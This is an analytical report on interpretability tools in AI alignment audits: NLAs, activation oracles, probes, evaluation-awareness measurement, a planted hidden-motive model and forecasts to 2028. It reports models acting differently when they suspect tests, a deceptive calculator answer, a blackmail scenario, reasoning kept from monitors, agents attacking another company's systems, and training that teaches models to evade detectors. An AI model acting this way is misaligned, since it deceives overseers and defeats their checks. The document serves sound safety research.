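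They could test these rules only on claims about the text, which can be checked against the original. Nobody has a record of a model's beliefs for checking claims about its reasoning. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer something from an activation that the model under study hadn't inferred itself. A linear probe is much less able to do this because it only computes a weighted sum.

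One case from the Opus 4.6 audit shows how much judgement this can take. The researchers asked the model for a sum whose answer was 491 and gave it a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, though its instructions were to report results accurately. The NLA's explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

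They checked part of this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual SAE features contributed to an output. The graph confirmed that the model had calculated 491 before using the tool and relied more on that answer than on the tool's result. It did not settle what the mention of deception meant.

A related tool, the activation oracle, is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about a model's activation, such as whether that model thinks it is in a test. This is convenient for a researcher who knows what to ask. In one set of experiments, activation oracles matched or beat the best other method on three of four auditing tasks, including finding a secret word that a model hinted at but never stated.

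However, the wording of a question can suggest an answer to the oracle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the questions changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. Asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers had used only one narrow dataset of questions, and better training would probably help. An NLA receives no question, so if it mentions Russian, the idea can't have come from a question's wording.

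### Measuring silent evaluation awareness

To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They had the NLA explain each activation, and a language model judged whether the explanation referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one of its 50 explanations did. When two of the researchers judged 186 explanations by hand, they agreed with the language model 97% of the time.

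They compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with real use. In a control group of 50 coding transcripts from inside Anthropic, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

The 5% line is only a rough guide. Two out of 50 is 4%, but with so few transcripts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with 6% flagged may be no different from ordinary coding. Some results are much clearer. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, against less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

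Because a single flagged explanation is enough to flag a transcript, the method is sensitive to mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of explanations, independently of one another, it would flag about 39% of transcripts with no awareness (1 − 0.99^50). The low rate of flagged transcripts in ordinary conversations suggests that the judge's error rate there is well below 1%. Mistakes might be more common for exam questions, because an NLA could describe one as a test even if the model didn't suspect it was being evaluated. The researchers designed the judge to distinguish such descriptions from real suspicion, but found this difficult.

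They also tried to alter the model's awareness to see whether the measurement would change too. On six evaluations, steering towards awareness increased the share of flagged transcripts and steering away reduced it. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A formal chemistry question, for instance, became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

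These experiments make it likely that the NLA detects something related to evaluation awareness, but they don't show that its percentages can be taken literally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare evaluations or conditions. In one evaluation, a simulated engineer plans to shut the model down, and the model finds information it could use to blackmail the engineer. The model expressed awareness in more of these transcripts than the NLA flagged. Random sampling of tokens may explain part of the gap. If awareness were visible at 20 of 5,000 tokens, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 18% of the time. But the NLA also missed awareness at tokens right next to the words where the model expressed it.

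A simpler method would be to show the model its transcript afterwards and ask whether it came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. Both concerns are reasonable, but comparing the two methods directly would show how much the NLA adds.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, Claude may suspect a test but should behave consistently anyway. An auditor therefore needs to know how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction. In the article, cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of this. The 43% figure counts transcripts in which awareness supposedly shaped a choice,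 but that choice could have been to act more cautiously or just to mention the test.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outsider without access to activations, tested this with a task that tempted models to cheat. The task was run with and without an added sentence stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts without the sentence and 7% with it, compared with 57% and 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a quick experiment on one task, and few real tests are labelled so plainly. Still, it suggests that good results in an obvious test are weaker evidence about Fable 5.2's behaviour outside tests than about Fable 5.1's.

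An outsider can add a sentence to a prompt, but can't remove a model's existing suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic can try to remove it by steering the model, as it did with Opus 4.7. If Anthropic reported how often every new model misbehaves with and without this steering, readers would learn more than they do from the share of transcripts that show signs of awareness.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

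Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model with a known hidden motive. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal the reason.

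An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor. It could question the model and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report went beyond listing the model's odd habits and established that the model knew they exploited known flaws in reward models.

Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found references to known biases of reward models in the explanations.

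NLAs also helped auditors who could search all the training data. NLAs made no difference when auditors could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents, because searching for "reward model" turned up those documents almost immediately. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

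In an earlier version of the test, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the misaligned model. This time the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA only on general text, which is a fair test of what happens when nobody knows which data caused a problem. But the NLA had an advantage because it began as a copy of the misaligned model and so already contained some of what that model had learned.

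The NLA also had to be trained on the right layer. The researchers chose one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but never reward models. In a real audit, nobody would know the best layer beforehand, so researchers would have to train NLAs on several layers or accept that they might miss the motive.

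An auditor that fails more than 85% of the time can still be useful if it is easy to rerun. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 72% to 80%. The people reading the ten reports would then have to recognise the correct one without knowing the answer, whereas the researchers here knew it.

### The cost of reading activations

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. The verbalizer is about the same size as the model it explains, so that model's price gives a rough estimate of the cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $40 per million output tokens. At that price, explaining 50 sampled tokens would cost about $1, a full 10,000-token transcript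 about $200, and a million-token record of an agent's work about $20,000. Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower, but they would also rise in proportion to length.

This helps explain why Anthropic used SAE features to monitor Mythos Preview's training. An SAE needs far less computation per activation than an NLA, so an automated system can run it on many transcripts, and researchers can use NLAs only on the few that look suspicious.

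The researchers also have to train the NLA. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model much smaller than the leading ones, the second stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the share of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Anthropic may not have to wait for a finished model before it starts, because an NLA trained on an early version appears to work on later ones too. An early start matters when new models come out as little as three weeks apart, as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview review the alignment report for Opus 4.7, the review noted that staff had written the report under real time pressure and left some things unexplained.

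### Who reads the results and who can act

Much of the reading is now automated. In the evaluation-awareness study, a language model judged the NLA's explanations, and a model also assigns the scores in recent audits. Researchers still have to decide which findings to investigate further and confirm them by other methods, as they did with the language switching.

The Russian replies were fairly easy to act on because the investigation found a set of faulty training examples that the people responsible for the data could correct. Facebook's Infer had a similar advantage because, during code review, it sent each warning to the person who had just written the code.

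It is less clear who should act on a finding that 43% of transcripts show evaluation awareness. Evaluation writers could make the tests more realistic, which reduced measured awareness in the NLA study. The training team could try to make the model's behaviour more consistent, though just training it to stop showing signs of awareness might teach it to hide them. Those who approve the release could give the behavioural tests less weight or delay the release. They could also go ahead, as they did with Opus 4.7 after judging a finding moderately concerning.

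Outside evaluators don't necessarily see this evidence. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but only to judge how much it might speed up AI research, not to assess its alignment. It used the model through Anthropic's API for ten business days. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the newest model's misalignment risk was low, but thought such judgements still came down to "vibes" after Anthropic had gathered its data. If so, white-box results may influence a decision without anyone being able to say how much.

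### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

In Anthropic's audits, researchers look for motives and beliefs that nobody has defined in advance. These audits are broader than Google's brief discussion of evaluation awareness in Gemini 3 Pro's safety report and OpenAI's use of probes to monitor its AI agents.

Anthropic also tends to publish more. After reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for GPT 5.5 "stingy" in *GPT 5.5*. Simula found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about whether test questions had leaked into its training data. However, a short card isn't evidence that the audit was short, because a developer can study its models' internals without publishing the results.

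Other developers can try the same method, because Anthropic has released its code for training NLAs, along with trained NLAs for several open models. Outsiders can use the released NLAs to measure how often the explanations are wrong, but only a developer can train an NLA on a model whose weights it keeps private.

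## Conditions and forecasts for routine use of interpretability

The software cases suggest a way to forecast which uses of interpretability will spread. The argument has three premises:

1. Engineers made analysis tools part of their routine work where certain conditions held, and tended to ignore or drop them where the conditions didn't hold.
2. Some uses of interpretability meet most of these conditions, and others meet few.
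3. People at AI developers take up or drop tools for much the same reasons as other engineers.

If all three are true, the uses that meet the most conditions should become routine first, and the conditions that the other uses don't meet should show what is holding them back.

The first premise rests on a few cases, mostly at large companies, and anyone who picks the conditions after seeing the outcomes can make them fit. Even so, they don't fit every case. Microsoft retired an accurate driver checker that met nearly all the conditions, and SHAP spread among data scientists who couldn't check its charts. Meeting the conditions makes people more likely to use a tool but doesn't guarantee it, and a tool can become routine without being accurate.

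This table gives a rough judgement of how three uses of interpretability stood in December 2026:

| Condition | Probes that monitor for misuse | Audits before release | Debugging during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that can be checked | Yes, against labelled examples | Partly | Often, by reading the training data |
| A place in existing work | Yes | Yes, at Anthropic | Partly |
| An owner able to fix the problem | Yes | Often unclear | Yes, if the cause is in the data |
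| No need for a specialist | Yes, once in place | No | No |
| An advantage over cheaper methods | Yes | Probably, and growing | In a few cases |
| Someone who pays for misses | Yes | Partly | Partly |

### Findings that can be checked

A developer who doubts a fuzzer's report can rerun the program on the saved input. A team can check a probe almost as directly, by comparing its alarms with labelled conversations. Claims about how a model computes something are harder to check, but Orgad and colleagues describe a suitable test. Suppose researchers claim to have found the part of a model that compares two items when it sorts a list. They should be able to change that part so that the model swaps two chosen items and otherwise behaves as before.

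Many of the findings that matter most to auditors, such as whether a model meant to deceive someone, don't lead to such clear predictions. Being unable to check a tool's findings can discourage people from using it at all. *From Technical Excellence to Practical Adoption* (Shahedi, Khouzam et al., 2025) describes a year of work with engineers at the telecoms company Ericsson on a tool for analysing traces, which are records of what a program did while it ran. One of the main problems was trusting automated results that the engineers couldn't validate. The researchers had expected them to object to complexity and a lack of automation. In a later survey, 31 of 40 people from industry and academia put quality and trust in the results ahead of technical sophistication.

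AI developers may apply lower standards to results they welcome. An audit that clears a model lets a release go ahead, much as a reassuring SHAP chart does, so nobody has an immediate reason to question it.

### A place in existing work

Facebook's engineers fixed almost none of the issues Infer reported until the reports appeared in code review. Probes that run in the software serving a model's answers are similarly well placed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read activations while the model writes. If they detect that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue, without an engineer having to look at a dashboard.

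Audits fit easily into the weeks before a release, but interpretability is harder to fit into training. According to *Section 4b*, Anthropic's pipeline for monitoring the training of Mythos Preview flagged transcripts in which a relevant SAE feature was in the top 1% of its activations, then grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour. This resembles running a static analyser every night, and the people training the model could ignore the results as Google's engineers ignored those from FindBugs.

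Another obstacle is that running a probe during training requires a developer to either modify the software that generates the model's answers or put each answer through the model a second time. Training runs are expensive, so the people in charge of them have good reason to resist extra complexity.

### An owner able to fix the problem

Infer sent its code review comments to the person who had just written the code. It is often less clear who should receive an interpretability finding. Orgad and colleagues list five possible audiences, from researchers who choose training data to policymakers and auditors who need a summary of the whole system. They advise researchers to say whose decision a finding should change.

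A probe's alarm can go straight to software that blocks the model's answer, and a faulty batch of training examples can go to whoever manages that data. But several teams could respond to widespread evaluation awareness, and none of them is clearly responsible for it.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* discusses a version of ChatGPT that was too eager to please its users. Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off", and Goodfire suggests better debugging tools might have traced this concern to a cause. That is plausible, though Goodfire sells such tools. But OpenAI released the model despite the warning, so a better diagnosis would have helped only if it had persuaded someone with the power to stop the release.

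### No need for a specialist

Driver developers could use Microsoft's checker because other people had already written its rules. Probes have the same advantage once a team has trained them. SAEs and NLAs still need someone who knows which results to believe. Orgad and colleagues report that people outside the field rarely adopt interpretability methods, especially when a simpler alternative exists, because the methods require a deep understanding of a model's internals and familiarity with specialised software.

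Ericsson's engineers had a similar problem with traces. Its systems typically produced 100,000 to 150,000 events a second. Most engineers could record traces with standard tools, but few could interpret them, and almost no team had a performance specialist. In controlled sessions, experts identified 85% of the performance problems that non-experts had missed entirely. Shahedi and colleagues responded by building some of the experts' knowledge into their tool. Because they evaluated the tool themselves, their study is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that the tool solves it.

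In one survey, 27 of 40 respondents preferred a tool that automated part of the analysis but left the user in control. If engineers at AI companies feel the same way, a tool that gives only a verdict may not satisfy them, even if they can use it without a specialist.

### An advantage over cheaper methods

Google put off deep static analysis partly because it still had plenty of simple checks to add. Interpretability also has to compete with simple methods. Probes take little compute, and they may catch attacks that other monitors miss. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares a linear probe with separate classifier models on about 7,000 exchanges in which people sought dangerous information about weapons. The researchers set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Adding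 a probe to a classifier should therefore help more than adding a second classifier of similar quality.

Other interpretability methods have a weaker record. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. They complain that researchers too often compare interpretability methods only with each other.

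A developer may also drop a sound check, including an interpretability tool, because it adds nothing to existing checks. For example, Anthropic reviewed a sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of Claude's training to see whether they agreed with Claude's constitution. It found nothing that existing checks weren't already catching, so it stopped running the review routinely.

In audits, the main low-effort alternative to interpretability is reading the model's written reasoning, and this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which models had to follow odd instructions about that reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about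 anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. A model with this ability might also be able to leave evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning.

Monitors that also read the model's actions are still effective. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra almost never evaded a monitor that saw the full record of its work, though that monitor was designed for the test with little concern for false alarms. Interpretability would have a clearer advantage where actions are ambiguous. For instance, a model that deliberately does badly on a test may look just like one that lacks the ability.

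### Someone who pays for misses

Some of Coverity's customers dismissed serious bugs because a crash would only lead to a phone call. At Facebook, a missed fault could do much more damage, so security engineers tolerated Zoncolan's false alarms.

AI developers have also begun to face consequences for problems they miss. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that OpenAI then slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security.

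That cost gives OpenAI a reason to look for misbehaviour, but not necessarily inside the model. Its new safeguards for Astra included stricter isolation, encryption, monitoring of everything the model writes and does when using tools, and alignment tests that can block internal use. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative, though it already uses probes as a first filter on its internal agents. After an incident, a developer can often show the benefit of tighter security more easily than that of an interpretability audit. Recent AI laws add some pressure to manage risks, but they don't specifically require evidence from a model's internals.

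### Where the comparison breaks down

Software faults often show in a program's behaviour. A model's hidden belief or motive may have no observable effect until long after release, so an auditor may have no failure to reproduce. Researchers can alter an activation and see whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the activation affects the behaviour, but their description of the activation may still be wrong.

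Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. The fix for Heartbleed took a few lines of code, whereas correcting a model usually means changing its training, which can affect other behaviour. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data to help the model distinguish dangerous biology requests from harmless ones. In tests without its other safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But it responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe requests, down from 95.8%. The models differ in other ways, so the added data may not explain either change. Developers can rarely afford to train a large model twice to test one change in its data, while programmers can usually test a small code change on its own.

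Researchers hope to fix a model's faults without retraining it, by editing only the parts responsible. Orgad and colleagues consider such editing one of the field's most actionable results but acknowledge that it isn't yet fully practical.

Interpretability tools also go out of date faster. An analyser for C programs can check next year's C programs with little change, but OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. At launch, the classifiers covered GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not Luna, the cheapest model in the family. Some of the work carries over to new models, but developers still have to recheck each tool.

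Anyone can run a free fuzzer on their own program, and hundreds of people at Google contributed static analysis checks. By contrast, only employees of a few companies can apply most interpretability methods to the strongest models. Outsiders can study open models, but their results may not carry over to the strongest ones. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators. More access would let outsiders find faults in the tools as well as the models.

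### Training against a detector

The comparison with software fails most seriously when a developer uses a detector to train the model. A program doesn't change to escape an analyser, but training changes a model in whatever way reduces its loss. Suppose a developer adds the score from a deception probe:

loss = task loss + λ × probe score

The number λ sets how much the probe's score matters. The model could reduce the score by no longer planning to deceive anyone, or by representing the same plan in a way the probe doesn't detect. Training tends to produce whichever change is easier, and the developer sees the same lower score either way. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* calls this kind of training the classic case of "the Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training on the signals a developer needs to detect misbehaviour.

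Suppose 10 of a developer's 100 models have a hidden fault, and a detector catches eight of them with no false alarms. Two of the 92 models that pass are faulty, or about 2%. If training has taught the faulty models to evade the detector, so that it catches only one, nine of the 99 models that pass are faulty, or about 9%. The developer would have estimated 10% before the test, so a pass would give very little evidence that a model has no fault.

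Some uses of a detector are less risky than others. If an audit leads someone to correct faulty training data, the model receives no direct reward for evading the audit. But if the developer keeps changing the training until the audit finds nothing, they may select a model with faults that the audit misses. After training against a fixed probe, the developer may still be able to train a new probe that works. Repeatedly retraining the probe during the run could be worse, because the model might learn to represent the plan in ways that no simple probe can detect. Researchers don't yet know how easily this happens, or whether a model that learned to evade a probe would also evade an NLA.

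Goodfire proposes "intentional design", which uses interpretability to shape what a model learns from each training example. The method is meant to avoid working against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss. One approach divides an adjustment into parts with recognisable meanings, then applies only the parts the developer wants. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes this as structurally different from penalising bad thoughts, but leaves open whether the difference is enough to protect the detector. Researchers should test this on small models before a developer uses the method on a model that the developer will later audit with the same tools.

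Keeping a detector out of training may not fully protect it either. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's written reasoning, yet the model's control over that reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. Activations could also become harder to interpret without anyone intending it. A developer therefore needs to keep testing its detectors on models with known faults, even detectors it never trains against.

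### AI agents and central teams

AI agents could remove some of the obstacles that stopped people from using software tools. An agent can read thousands of explanations, more than most people would have the patience to read, and Anthropic already uses agents to investigate transcripts.

OpenAI tests a related skill in an evaluation based on 41 real bugs from its research. The evaluation also includes six auditing tasks, in which a model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on the debugging tasks but solved only some of the difficult ones. Newer models are probably better.

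But the agents make mistakes too. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, quoted by Axios, had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". An agent based on the model under audit might share that model's faults or help to conceal them. Developers could measure how often agents miss problems by planting known ones in the material and counting how many the agents report. This would take specialist work, but far less than having specialists read everything.

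A central team can also spare other engineers from learning the tools. Only two or three people maintained Google's Tricorder in 2015, and Facebook's security engineers dealt with Zoncolan's doubtful alarms for the whole company. Axios reports that every frontier AI developer now has a team that tries to work out what its models are doing. Such a team could adapt the tools to each new model, confirm the findings and pass them to people who can act on them.

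This is a convincing answer to the shortage of specialists, and it means limited outside access need not prevent routine use inside a company. But a central team can become a bottleneck if it has to sort every finding by hand, as Google's BugBot team did, and engineers on other teams may still decline to fix what it reports.

### Amodei's target and other predictions

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. People sometimes confuse this target with his longer-term prediction. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). He called this an "MRI for AI" and worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive first.

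That goal was still far off. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them.

Since then, Anthropic has made interpretability a regular part of its audits. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a goal for 1 October that included using interpretability findings in alignment assessments and testing the company's methods on deliberately misaligned models. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that all recent system cards contained evidence from interpretability. It said it had also used misaligned models to test its arguments about alignment, but less extensively than intended. It retired the goal while considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

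Reliable detection is a much higher standard than regular use. In Anthropic's published test on a model with a planted motive, auditors using an NLA succeeded at most 15% of the time when they had no access to the training data. To meet Amodei's target, auditors would presumably have to find more than half of a varied set of problems without raising many false alarms. In its October 2026 review, METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

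In a September 2026 post quoted by Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard". He thought auditors would need new techniques to keep up, such as ones based on interpretability. Anthropic may have better tools that it hasn't published, and AI could greatly speed up its research. But on the public evidence, Anthropic looks unlikely to reach the target even by the end of 2027.

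Other predictions range from modest to very ambitious. Wiblin's summary of his interview with Nanda suggests that recognising 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful if developers combined interpretability with other methods. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* reports that Eric Ho, Goodfire's founder, predicts people will fully decode neural networks by 2028. Ho has a commercial interest in the field, and his prediction is hard to test without a definition of "fully decode".

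In a May 2026 position paper, Orgad and colleagues recommend changes to the field but do not predict when interpretability will become routine. They argue that the field needs better ways to judge its results more than it needs new methods. They would judge work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

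They also accept that people who build models will need decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort, and that many lines of research don't yet have it. Better evaluation would help provide that evidence, much as Google's 10% limit helped it choose useful warnings. But changing how researchers judge papers can't solve the whole problem, because developers also have to give someone the time and authority to act on the findings.

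### Forecasts for the end of 2028

The probabilities below are the author's estimates. "Frontier developers" means the five companies with the most capable models at the end of 2028, according to a widely used public index.

| By 31 December 2028 | Author's probability | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Most frontier developers use probes in production | 90% | At least three of the five say publicly that classifiers reading activations run on customers' conversations |
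| Three or more frontier developers use white-box analysis in every major release | 45% | At each of the three, every system card for a new flagship model in 2028 reports a safety finding from that model's activations or weights |
| Training engineers use interpretability daily | 25% | A frontier developer publishes usage records or a staff survey showing that at least half the people who train its main models use it on a typical working day |
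| A developer blocks a release mainly on evidence from a model's internals | 10% | A frontier developer says that it cancelled a release or delayed it by at least 30 days, and that behavioural evidence alone would not have led it to do so |

The first forecast requires little change from current practice. Google and OpenAI already run such classifiers in their products, and Anthropic's researchers consider their own version ready for production. The forecast could fail if another method needed as little compute, or if companies stopped describing their safeguards.

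White-box analysis would have to become standard at two developers besides Anthropic. OpenAI has a strong reason to adopt it, because the company has said it won't accept further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations. Google DeepMind has the necessary expertise. But a single release without a published finding would disqualify a developer, and some may do the analysis without publishing it. If publication weren't required, the author would put the probability at 65%, but outsiders couldn't reliably tell whether that forecast had come true.

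Daily use by training engineers is harder to predict because their job is changing. Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its AI could automate the work of large teams of researchers, or greatly speed it up. An engineer who acts on an agent's report about a model's internals should count as a user. If agents find and correct faults by themselves, the forecast could be wrong even though the tools are in constant use.

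A blocked release has the lowest probability, even though there will be many releases that could be blocked. Anthropic released at least four models between 24 July and 9 November 2026. If three developers each made ten major releases a year, there would be about 60 by the end of 2028. If each release had an equal and independent chance of being blocked, a 10% probability of at least one block would mean a chance of about 1 in 570 per release.

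The estimate is low because an alarming internal finding would normally lead auditors to look for matching behaviour. If they found it, the behaviour would probably become the main reason for delaying release. If they didn't, people who wanted to release the model could question the finding. Amodei expected in 2025 that formal tests of a model's internals would probably become a key part of how Anthropic deploys its most capable models. A blind trial in which auditors found most of a varied set of planted faults using only internal evidence would make that more realistic and justify a much higher estimate.
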